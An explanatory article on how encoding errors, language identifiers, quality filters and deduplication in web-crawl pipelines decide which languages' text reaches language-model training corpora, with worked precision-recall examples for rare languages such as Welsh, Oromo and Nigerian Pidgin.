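# How language identification, quality filters and encoding errors decide whose text reaches language models

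## How web pages become training text

Language models learn from trillions of words, mostly from the public web. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers. Builders of open corpora (large collections of text for training or testing models) mostly start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. The archive grows by about one snapshot a month, and Common Crawl reports that the October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes before compression.

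A page in that archive is a string of bytes in which markup, scripts, menus and adverts surround the author's text. Before training, software has to turn the bytes into characters, extract the main text, identify its language, filter out low-quality text and remove copies. Nobody can check billions of pages by eye, so a mistake in one of these programs affects every page of the same sort.

Errors in language identification, quality filtering and encoding can remove text, so that no model trains on it, or leave it in the corpus with the wrong language label or scrambled letters. A corpus labelled as fifty million words of Yoruba can then be partly other languages or garbled text. Removed text is hard to notice because someone has to search the discarded pages to find it. Mislabelled and garbled text stays in the published corpus, where anyone who reads the language can spot it.

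The steps are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a village society in Wales announces a concert on its website. The notice is mostly in Welsh, with two sentences of English at the bottom. It gives a ticket price of £5 and links to a PDF of the programme.

### The crawl

The crawler works through a list of addresses, skipping any page whose site owner forbids crawling or whose server doesn't respond. It also limits the load it puts on web servers, and Common Crawl (2024) warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented as a result. The crawler cuts off large files, at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and at 5 mebibytes since then. The concert notice is far smaller than either limit, but the PDF may be cut off, and it may then not open properly because a PDF's index to its contents is at the end of the file.

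### Bytes, characters and fonts

A byte is eight binary digits and can hold any of 256 values. Unicode, the international standard for characters, gives each character a number called a code point; the pound sign's is U+00A3. A character encoding maps stored bytes to characters, and UTF-8 is the usual one on the web. In UTF-8, a capital A takes one byte, £ takes two, € takes three, and some rarer symbols take four (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*).

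Older encodings gave each character a single byte, which left room for only one region's letters. Latin-1, once common in Western Europe, has a pound sign but no ŵ, a letter Welsh uses. If a program reads the UTF-8 notice as Latin-1, it treats the pound sign's two bytes as two characters, "Â£", so a stray letter appears before the price. This kind of garbling is called mojibake.

So the decoder has to pick the right rule, but a page's own declarations are unreliable. Common Crawl says it is extremely common for the headers sent with a page to contradict the page itself on its language or byte encoding. For its statistics, the organisation uses a program called Apache Tika to detect the encoding automatically. Di Cristofaro cites a figure of 98.3% for the share of websites using UTF-8 by July 2024, so most pages pose no problem. For the others, choosing the wrong rule damages every later step.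 Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), the program behind Common Crawl's language labels, takes UTF-8 text as input, according to rOpenSci's *R Wrapper for Google's Compact Language Detector 2*.

Finally, a font supplies the shape, or glyph, that appears on the screen for each code point. The file stores only the code point, so two characters can look identical and still be different data, like the Latin A and the Cyrillic А. A designer can also make a font that draws a Hindi letter wherever the file has a Latin one. A page written this way is readable in that font but becomes nonsense in a training corpus, which doesn't include the font.

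### Extraction

Common Crawl publishes each snapshot as raw pages and as a text-only version. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed raw files and 5.84 tebibytes of text. Most of the difference is markup and code that is unwanted in training text.

The text-only files still contain a lot of menus and boilerplate, so Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, went back to the raw pages. FineWeb is an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the company Hugging Face. Its builders tested each step by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing their scores on eight English benchmarks. Models trained on text extracted with trafilatura, a program designed to keep only the main text of a page, were clearly better than those trained on the ready-made text files.

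Many captures have little text to extract. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran trafilatura on samples from 71 snapshots and set a minimum of 500 characters, roughly 80 words of English. They estimate that 58% of captures pass. A short concert notice could easily fall below such a minimum.

PDFs need separate treatment because they mainly record where each glyph goes on the page, so software has to reconstruct the characters and the reading order. The April 2026 snapshot is about 90% HTML, but Hugging Face still counts tens of millions of PDFs in it. A pipeline that takes text only from HTML would miss a concert programme published as a PDF.

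### Language identification

A language identifier is a program that labels a piece of text with its language. Large neural networks can do this, but *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes Hugging Face's companion corpus for languages other than English, notes that they are too slow and expensive for billions of pages. Most corpus builders use much simpler models of character n-grams, which are short runs of characters. For example, the Welsh word for concert, *cyngerdd*, contains the three-character runs "cyn", "yng", "nge", "ger", "erd" and "rdd". English text often contains "ger" but almost never "rdd".

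In an identifier of the fastText kind (fastText is an open-source text classifier), every n-gram has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learned from texts whose language was already known. The program averages the vectors of all the n-grams in the text. Call the average $h$. Each language $\ell$ has a vector of weights $w_\ell$, and its score is

$$p_\ell = \frac{\exp(w_\ell \cdot h)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot h)}$$

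where the sum in the denominator runs over all the languages that the program covers. The highest score supplies the label, and a cutoff then keeps or drops the page. FineWeb's builders kept a page as English if English came top with at least 0.65.

The scores always add up to one across the languages the identifier covers. Text in any other language still gets scores for those languages, so it either falls below the cutoff and is dropped or is labelled as one of them. The standard fastText identifier covers 176 languages, while GlotLID, a newer one, covers 1,880 and adds labels for noise and for scripts it does not support. The English sentences at the foot of the concert notice lower its Welsh score, and on a page with equal parts of each language, neither may reach 0.65.

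The choice of cutoff is partly a matter of taste. The multilingual corpus mC4 uses 0.7 for every language, and CC-100 uses 0.5. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set each language's cutoff at one standard deviation below its median score, within limits of 0.3 and 0.9. Their test models did best with cutoffs above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian. For Swahili the best cutoff was around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labeled Swahili. Benchmark scores cannot show how much of the removed text was actually Swahili.

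About 40% of documents passed FineWeb's English cutoff of 0.65, and the remaining 60% were used to build FineWeb2. Rejected documents are usually not reused. When Leon-Leee, in *about language distribution*, asked about the languages in another open corpus with the same cutoff, the reply was that its builders had discarded the non-English documents without processing them.

### Quality filters

A quality filter removes documents that the corpus builder considers unfit for training. Web text contains a lot of gibberish and boilerplate, and models trained without it perform better. There are a few types of quality filter.

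Some filters apply fixed rules to simple features of the text. The rules used for Gopher, a Google DeepMind model, check word count, repetition and the presence of very common words such as "the". The rules for C4, an early English web corpus, remove every line that does not end in a punctuation mark and every page with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. The punctuation rule would probably remove the date, time and price from the concert notice. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one at a time, this rule gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it also removed around 30% of all tokens, against 2.8% for the curly bracket rule. They then wrote their own rules, which performed better and removed less.

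A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses used to exclude pages. C4 discards any page that contains even one word from a list of "bad words", whatever the page is about. FineWeb's blocklist contains the addresses of adult sites instead.

Perplexity filters use a small language model as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly that model predicts a text of $N$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

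CC-100 consists of web text that had low perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia, which means the model predicted its words well. If the model gives every word a chance of one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Keeping only low-perplexity text favours writing that reads like an encyclopedia.

Classifiers learn from examples of good and ordinary text. For GPT-3's filter, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and a collection named WebText as the good examples. WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as highly educational.

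All of these filters compare a page with somebody's idea of normal or good text. Developers usually test a filter by checking whether models trained on the filtered text score higher, but a filter can pass that test while removing one group's writing far more often than another's.

### Duplicates

Websites copy each other, and successive snapshots repeatedly capture the same page. FineWeb's builders looked for near-copies with a method called MinHash, which takes every run of five words in a document and reduces the set to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction $s$ of their five-word runs, that happens with probability $1-(1-s^8)^{14}$, which is about 5% when they share half their runs, 77% at three quarters and almost 100% at nine tenths. The builders kept one randomly chosen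 document from each cluster of duplicates.

Removing more duplicates did not improve the corpus. Deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, newest first, removed as much as 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In the 2013 snapshot that Penedo and colleagues examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the text removed, with more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online for years and so reappear in later snapshots, whereas junk is often unique. The builders instead removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which cut the corpus from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

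The order of the steps varies. FineWeb2, for example, removes duplicates before quality filtering. It also needs a way to find five-word runs in languages that put no spaces between words. For languages without their own word splitter, its builders used one from the closest related language they could find.

### Measuring the mistakes

Suppose that an identifier sorts 10,000 pages, of which 200 are really in Welsh.

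| | Labelled Welsh | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really Welsh | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Another language | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

Recall is the share of the real Welsh that the identifier keeps: 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of the pages with a Welsh label that really are Welsh: 160 of 258, or 62%. The false positive rate is the share of pages in other languages that wrongly get the Welsh label, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. F1 folds precision and recall into a single score, their harmonic mean:

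$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score here is 0.70. The score alone doesn't show whether the language identifier is losing text in the target language (low recall) or letting in too much text in other languages (low precision). Because Welsh pages were rare to begin with, a false positive rate of only 1% produced a "Welsh" corpus that is 38% non-Welsh. For quality filters, recall is the share of good text that gets through.

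### Which languages Common Crawl holds

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares languages' shares of Common Crawl pages with their shares of the world's speakers.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
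| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Common Crawl's language figures come from a language identifier, CLD2, which distinguishes 160 languages and can return up to three for a page. The published shares count only the first language, and only for HTML pages. Using the same labels, Visokay and colleagues estimate that for August 2026, 35.9% of pages with enough text are in English alone, 25.0% combine English with another language, and 37.3% have no English. English's share of these pages is therefore a little over a third if mixed pages don't count as English, and about three fifths if they do.

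The number of articles counted in each language depends on the language identifier. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, includes labels from two identifiers. GlotLID labels 506.8 million articles as English and CommonLingua labels 521.3 million, a difference of 14.5 million even though English has plenty of training data.

A language's share of pages can differ from its share of text. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, Latin accounts for 0.3% of HTML documents but 4.3% of tokens, because a few of the Latin documents are very long.

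The published figures for small languages are tiny. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tabulation that nobody has reviewed, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages in August 2026 and Amharic at 0.0046%. At that rate, about one page in 8,000 would be in Gujarati, which has some 65 million native speakers, and the language identifier may have mislabeled some of those pages.

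## Why rare languages are hard to pick out of the web

Welsh is far rarer on the web than the one page in 50 assumed in the Welsh example. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) puts Welsh at 0.0094% of a 2025 snapshot, Māori at 0.0014%, Romansh at 0.0011% and Greenlandic at 0.0009%. When a language is this rare, an identifier that hardly ever makes a mistake can still produce a corpus mostly in other languages.

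### Precision on a crawl

Take a crawl of $N$ pages, and let $x$ be the share of them in the language you want. An identifier with recall $r$ finds $xrN$ of these pages. The other $(1-x)N$ pages are in other languages, and with a false positive rate of $f$ the identifier wrongly adds $(1-x)fN$ of them. Dividing the correct pages by all the labelled pages gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

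$$p = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Suppose one page in 100,000 is in a particular language, roughly Romansh's share, and a language identifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.006%. Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot of 2.16 billion pages would then contain 21,600 pages in that language. The identifier would find 20,520 of them and add about 129,600 pages in other languages, so only 14% of the resulting corpus would be in the right language.

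The obvious fix is a stricter cutoff. Suppose that it reduces the false positive rate to 0.0001% and recall to 50%.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages | 20,520 | 10,800 |
| Wrong pages | 129,600 | 2,160 |
| Precision | 14% | 83% |
| Share of the language lost | 5% | 50% |

The corpus builder can keep 150,000 pages, most of them in other languages, or cut the set to 13,000 that are mostly in the target language, which discards half of the pages actually written in it. Avoiding this trade-off requires a better identifier or extra information about the pages.

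The formula also gives the accuracy required. Precision reaches 50% when $f$ is about equal to $xr$, which here means one mistake per 100,000 pages. For 90% precision, $f$ has to be about one in a million. An ordinary test can't measure rates that low, because an identifier with either rate would usually make no mistakes on 10,000 test texts in other languages.

Published test scores overstate how well language identifiers pick out rare languages on the web, because test sets usually contain similar amounts of each language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an identifier with 99% precision and 99% recall on such a test, and a false positive rate of 0.01%. If 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the target language, the identifier finds 9,900 of them but also wrongly labels 10 million other pages as being in that language,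 so its precision falls from 99% to just under 0.1%.

*GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) reports average false positive rates of 0.0003%, 0.016% and 0.030% on three test sets for the language identifier GlotLID, version 3.0. If one page in 100,000 is in a given language and the identifier finds 95% of those pages, then at these rates 76%, 6% and 3% of the pages it labels as that language would actually be in it. The lowest rate comes from text drawn from the same sources as GlotLID's training data, so the other two are probably better guides to the web. The rate for a particular language can be much higher or lower than these averages.

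### Large relatives

The false positive rate for a language is an average over all the other text in the crawl. Most other languages may contribute nothing to it, while one large, related language contributes nearly everything. For Nigerian Pidgin, that language is English. If an identifier mistook one English page in a thousand for Pidgin, and English made up 40% of the crawl, those errors alone would add 0.04 percentage points to the false positive rate. If one page in 100,000 were Pidgin and the identifier found 95% of them, only about 2% of the pages it labeled Pidgin would be correct.

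A stricter cutoff doesn't help much here. It raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the right ones, and some text is the same in Pidgin and English. Caswell and colleagues give "Structured, goal-oriented education" as an example of formal Pidgin, but it is also plain English.

The trade-off also affects how developers train an identifier. If they use the languages' true frequencies, the identifier almost never picks the rare language. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that is 100 times as probable under a model of the rare language as under a model of English. If English makes up 40% of all text and the rare language one millionth, English is still 4,000 times as likely. Developers therefore often give the identifier extra examples of rare languages. This improves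 recall, but the identifier also mislabels more text as those languages.

Another way to be strict is to run two identifiers and keep only the text on which they agree. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLID-v3*, using GlotLID and their own identifier on three regional languages of northern Italy. Precision rose to 98.5%, from 96.5% and 97.6% for the two identifiers separately, but the rule removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On a small set of tweets by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, the two identifiers never agreed on a correct label, so the rule found none of the text in any of the three languages.

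### A crawl for a thousand languages

Much of what researchers know about these failures goes back to work by Caswell and colleagues at Google Research, who wanted to collect web text in a thousand languages. They trained character n-gram identifiers on up to 1,629 languages, using text from Wikipedia, sites known to be in a particular language, and native speakers who wrote sentences on request. The largest identifier had a median F1 of 97.9% on test text kept out of the training data.

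The team then ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. They labelled each sentence separately and kept only those that matched the document's most common label, but for most of the languages the result was still too noisy to use. When fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, judged samples in 17 languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was only about 5%. Seventeen languages are too few to estimate the share for rare languages in general, but the choice of languages can't explain a gap as large as the one between 97% and 5%.

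The share of correct sentences ranged from zero for Guinea-Bissau Creole to 98.8% for Divehi, which is spoken in the Maldives and has its own script. But a unique script doesn't guarantee accuracy. Only 16% of the sentences labeled Cherokee were Cherokee, because people online decorate English with Cherokee letters that look like Latin ones.

Each label tended to attract its own kind of rubbish. The team measured some of it with simple pattern searches.

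| Label | What the search found | Share of the crawled text |
|---|---|---|
| Dimli | HTML code | 93.1% |
| Varhadi | Garbled text from PDFs | 90.8% |
| Lambadi | Letters separated by spaces, mostly Telugu | 72.1% |
| Oromo | The English word "essay" | 64.4% |
| Fula | Web addresses | 44.5% |

In an n-gram language identifier, a few very common letter runs can outweigh everything else in a sentence. This is how English pages selling essays to students came to be labelled as Oromo, an Ethiopian language that looks nothing like English. The pages repeat the word "essay", and "essa" is the fifth most common four-letter run in the Oromo training text. Half of the sentences labelled Oromo contained "essa" at least three times. The same weakness explains why a long string of repeated letters was labelled Pular. Text with a space between every letter causes a different problem, since it contains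 none of the usual runs.

Other errors came from confusion between related languages, and from training text that was unlike the web. The Chechen sample, for instance, used the digit 1 in place of a letter missing from many keyboards. Among 100 billion documents, even a very rare kind of error can produce more junk than there is real text in a small language.

Caswell and colleagues also looked at OSCAR, a public corpus built from Common Crawl with a fastText identifier whose developers had not boosted rare languages. It shows the other side of the trade-off. Median precision among its 30 smallest languages was 89%, but the median corpus had about 40 sentences. Some of these corpora were still worthless, such as the "Somali" one, which had 42 sentences, none of them in Somali.

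### Wordlists and a larger model

Caswell and colleagues tested two remedies. The one that takes less computation checks whole words after the identifier has labeled the text. In its simplest form, the filter keeps a sentence if at least 20% of its words are on a list of known words in the language. An English sentence about essays fails the Oromo filter even if its letter sequences resemble Oromo.

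This doesn't work for Nigerian Pidgin, because most English words are also Pidgin words. For such cases the team made short lists of distinctive words, like *wetin* ("what"), and kept any sentence with at least one of them. They ranked words by how often each appeared in the language compared with 7 million random web sentences, and further penalized words found in many other languages. They made each list long enough to catch at least 90% of the real sentences in a clean test set.

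The second remedy was a better identifier. The team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on labeled clean text and unlabeled, noisy crawled text at the same time. On clean test sets, it produced about 40% fewer false positives than the n-gram identifier. The effect on the crawled text varied a lot. The table gives the percentage of sentences in the right language.

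| Language | No filter | 20% known words | One distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2.1 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 94.6 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 17 languages in the published results, the transformer raised median precision from 6% to 60%, and the simple wordlist filter reached 59%, so the transformer isn't clearly the better remedy for a typical language. The headline figures show a larger gain for the transformer, from 5.5% to 71.2%. It did much better than the wordlist filter on Bhojpuri, which shares many words with Hindi, and much worse on Oromo and Cherokee. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which has to be separated from Portuguese.

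Both remedies appear to lose very little real text in the team's tests on clean sentences, but the results for Ahirani, an Indian language that overlaps with Hindi, suggest that losses on the web can be much larger. Before filtering, 49.1% of the sentences labelled Ahirani were correct. The transformer removed 86.6% of the sentences, and 96.4% of the rest were correct, so the correct sentences it kept made up 12.9% of the original crawl. If the samples are representative, the filter removed about three quarters of the real Ahirani, even though its recall on the clean test was 98.6%.

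The team built two corpora covering 600 languages. Outside the 100 largest languages, the median language had 970,000 sentences in the corpus designed for recall and 100,000 in the one the transformer had also filtered.

Wordlists are fast enough to filter billions of pages, and Penedo and colleagues later used the idea in FineWeb2. In *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem* (2025), Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured the effect of making a wordlist filter stricter. They mixed 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole with 9,800 in French and varied the number of distinctive Creole words an article needed to pass.

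| Distinctive words needed | Creole articles kept (of 200) | French articles let in (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 |
| 3 | 176 | 38 |
| 5 | 158 | 4 |
| 10 | 118 | 0 |
| 15 | 44 | 0 |

On this test, which was 2% Creole, five words looks like a good compromise, with 79% recall and 98% precision. If only one page in 100,000 were in Creole and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 2%.

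The same researchers applied their filter to documents that FineWeb2's builders had removed. For one label covering Lesser Antillean Creole, about 7,400 removed documents passed, compared with 900 in the published corpus. A researcher who knew the languages found that most of the removed documents that passed, across all the Creoles tested, were in the right language or a close relative. Some of the removed text was therefore real Creole, but the check didn't measure exactly how much.

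### Languages the identifier does not know

If the identifier has no label for a language, its recall for that language is zero, and any text that passes the cutoff ends up in another language's corpus. Most of the "Uyghur" text that Caswell and colleagues collected was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their identifier had learned both languages only in Cyrillic.

Fedorova and colleagues found several cases of mislabelled text in HPLT 3.0, a large web corpus. An earlier version of their identifier recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs write in Latin script, and about half of the "Bosnian" text in a manual check was Latin-script Serbian. The label for Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, became what they call a "trash bin" for noise and unknown languages. Some text in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language for which the identifier had no label, was also labelled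 Ligurian.

fastText can't be relied on to give unknown text a low score, because of how it stores character n-grams. To save memory, it assigns every n-gram to one of a fixed number of slots, each with its own vector. An n-gram that never occurred in training still lands in a slot, often one it shares with n-grams from a known language. As Kargaran and colleagues explain, the identifier can therefore give a known language a high score even when the text is in a script absent from its training data. They added 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts without reliable training data and trained them on random strings of characters from those scripts. These labels catch unknown scripts but not unknown languages written in familiar scripts.

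Common Crawl's language statistics have no figures for Cornish, Sardinian or Walloon because CLD2 can't recognise them. For the languages CLD2 does recognise, the published shares include false positives, so the $x$ in the precision formula is uncertain.

Dent and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that language identifiers should use information about where a text comes from. They typed a sentence of Louisiana Creole into Google Translate, which labelled it Bambara, a West African language. Only a few thousand people speak Louisiana Creole, so its share of the web is practically zero, but in an online group for learners it may be one of only two languages in regular use. Knowing that a text comes from such a group greatly raises the expected share of Louisiana Creole and rules out Bambara.

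The French Guianese test gives some support for this. When the researchers limited GlotLID to French, English and French Guianese Creole, its recall for the Creole rose from 91% to 100%, with no false positives. However, the test used clean Wikipedia articles, some of which GlotLID may have seen in training. On an open crawl, somebody still has to find the right sites. Common Crawl has asked volunteers to suggest pages in languages other than English, and by September 2025 it had added more than 4,700 addresses to the list it starts crawling from.

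### Disputed boundaries

Some texts have no single correct label because they are valid in more than one language or written standard. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases, gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. A native speaker who rechecked a set of Nynorsk samples for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% were also valid Bokmål. A test that accepts only one label per text counts the other valid label as an error.

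Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, however. The same researchers examined a sample of mislabelled speeches from the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian parliaments. About 20% had no clear sign of their language, while another 22% had clear signs but the identifiers still got them wrong. In a few cases, the identifier had correctly labelled a speech in a minority language, but the test data was labelled as if everyone in a parliament speaks the country's main language.

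Overlapping language codes also make identification harder. The international standard ISO 639-3 has three-letter codes for both individual languages and macrolanguages, which are groups of closely related varieties. Norwegian has one code for the group and one for each of its written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. If an identifier includes both kinds of code, it may split its score between them. A Nynorsk page could get 0.45 for Nynorsk and 0.45 for Norwegian, and a cutoff of 0.5 would discard it even though its combined score for Norwegian was 0.9.

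To avoid this, Kargaran and colleagues removed some group labels and merged some individual languages. For example, they put the Persian of Iran and the Dari of Afghanistan under a single Farsi label. Fedorova and colleagues did the same, and also merged eight Arabic dialects. Merging removes a source of errors, but users can no longer select text in just one of those dialects by its label. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, by contrast uses the individual codes for Arabic dialects, but has no separate Filipino dataset alongside Tagalog, although the standard treats them as two languages.

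Two sources sometimes use the same code for different languages. Caswell and colleagues warn that *als* means Tosk Albanian in ISO 639-3 but Swiss German on Wikipedia, so a careless corpus builder could mix the two.

A dataset can be labeled with the right language and still leave out some of its dialects. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) found that in FLEURS, a collection of recorded speech, the Fula recordings contain only the variety spoken in Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. The Cape Verdean Creole recordings come entirely from the southern islands. The dataset's description mentions neither limitation. A language identifier trained on text with similar gaps may work well for one dialect and miss another, and a test set with the same gaps wouldn't reveal the problem.

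## How accurate language identifiers are on real web text

Developers usually test language identifiers on clean, edited text, where they score well. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) reported an average F1 of 0.93 across 201 languages for OpenLID, the identifier behind the HPLT web corpora. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a much harder test, made of web text labelled by people who speak the languages. All eight identifiers tested on it scored lower than they did on clean translated sentences.

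### How speakers labelled the text

CommonLID has 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties. A line is the text between two line breaks, so it can be a paragraph, a headline or a menu item, and the average length is 216 characters. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, labelled the text. Anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper.

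Web pages in languages such as Breton are too rare to find by reading pages at random, so the researchers selected candidates automatically. They ran three language identifiers (fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID) on two Common Crawl snapshots and took up to 1,000 documents per language for each identifier in each snapshot. They added up to 4,000 documents per language from MADLAD-400, an existing web corpus. Each volunteer chose a language, looked at documents with that label and highlighted the text that was actually in that language.

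Text that all of these tools miss therefore could not enter the test. For some languages the tools found so few documents that volunteers ran out of text to label. The finished set has 43,189 lines of Uzbek but only four of Zulu, two of Nigerian Pidgin and one of Irish. The researchers also removed short and noisy documents before labelling, so CommonLID is probably still cleaner than the crawl.

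Many of the highlighted passages contained stray English, such as menus and "related articles" links. To remove it, the researchers ran another identifier, langid.py, and deleted the lines it labeled as English. It mislabeled so many lines of Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona as English that they had to exempt those five languages from the filter.

Only about 13% of the lines were labeled by more than one volunteer. The volunteers disagreed on 3.2% of these, and more than half of the disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

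### Clean sentences and web lines

The usual test on clean text is FLORES+, a set of sentences from wiki articles, professionally translated into more than 200 language varieties. The table gives F1 as a percentage, macro-averaged so that every language counts equally, however many lines it has. The number of languages in each average is in brackets.

| Identifier | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID, all 109 |
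|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| fastText (Meta's version) | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) | 46.4 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) | 34.3 |
| AfroLID (African languages) | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) | 9.2 |

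GlotLID covers 96 of the 109 varieties, so its score of 68.6 falls to 60.4 when the other 13 are counted as zeros. Common Crawl (2026) uses the lower figure when it reports that the best system reached only 60.

CLD2's score of 79.3 covers only 68 of the varieties and leaves out many of the difficult ones, so it doesn't prove that CLD2 is better than GlotLID on web text. On a shared set of 76 languages, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7, but the researchers pooled lines from all six of their test sets, most of which are clean. CLD2's score drops less than GlotLID's from FLORES+ to CommonLID, perhaps because its developers trained it on web pages, while GlotLID's developers left out ordinary web text. CLD2 is about 14 times as fast as GlotLID.

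Some of the fall from 96.5 to 68.6 comes from how the test is put together, rather than from the move to web text. Polish is common on the web, but it had few volunteers, so CommonLID has only one line of it. If an identifier labels that line correctly but also labels nine of the other 373,229 lines as Polish, its precision for Polish is 10% and its F1 is 18%. That score counts as much in the average as the score for Uzbek. The researchers dropped languages with fewer than 300 examples from three of their other test sets, partly to avoid unrepresentative scores like this, but CommonLID's average includes 31 varieties with fewer than 100 lines.

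Overlapping labels also cause problems, since some volunteers marked lines as Arabic and others as Standard Arabic. Pleias' *CommonLingua* (2026), an AI company's documentation of its newer identifier, rescores GlotLID on CommonLID. GlotLID's accuracy per line was 57.7% with strict labels and 71.3% when equivalent labels counted as the same. About a third of its apparent errors were therefore disagreements over naming, but it still got more than a quarter of the lines wrong.

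Many of the GlotLID errors that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list involve short lines full of names. GlotLID labelled "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. It labelled the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans and a Spanish listing for a Peugeot pepper mill as Finnish. Lines like these contain little language, and losing them would do little harm to an English or Spanish corpus, but they can outnumber the genuine text in a small one like Banjar's.

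One of the listed errors is probably the volunteer's rather than GlotLID's. A line about religious freedom for Uyghurs is labelled Uzbek in the test, but GlotLID identified it as Uyghur, and its spelling and word endings match Uyghur in Latin script. Pleias also found mislabelled data, and dropped Lingala from its evaluation because most of the Lingala samples were in other, closely related languages.

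### The Bible as training text and test text

*GlotLID* (2023) introduced an identifier for 1,665 languages, when good ones covered about 300. For most of these languages, the only sizeable source of training text is a translation of the Bible or other religious writing.

The same translations are also the obvious text to test on. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible text across 927 languages, but for most of the less common ones it had been trained only on the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently measure accuracy meaningfully for the lowest-resource languages, because no separate text exists to test on. pyFranc, likewise tested on text it was trained on, scores 95.9 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but 61.3 on CommonLID.

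Van der Goot (2025), in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, measured the effect of training text more directly by training identifiers from scratch on one kind of text and testing them on others. Comparing scores across test sets can't isolate this effect because the languages differ too. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two identifiers trained only on religious text. Naive Bayes is a simple method, also used by CLD2, that treats each n-gram as separate evidence.

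| Tested on | fastText | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Religious text | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Wikipedia | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| News | 84.1 | 86.4 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | 72.3 | 80.8 |
| Social media | 68.8 | 82.6 |

FastText scores almost 30 points lower on social media than on scripture, and naive Bayes drops about half as much. Training on religious text, news and Wikipedia together raised fastText's score on news to 96.1, but it reached only 72.4 on social media, which was still missing from the training data. Adding more languages, scripts or language families made only a small difference, so the kind of text matters more.

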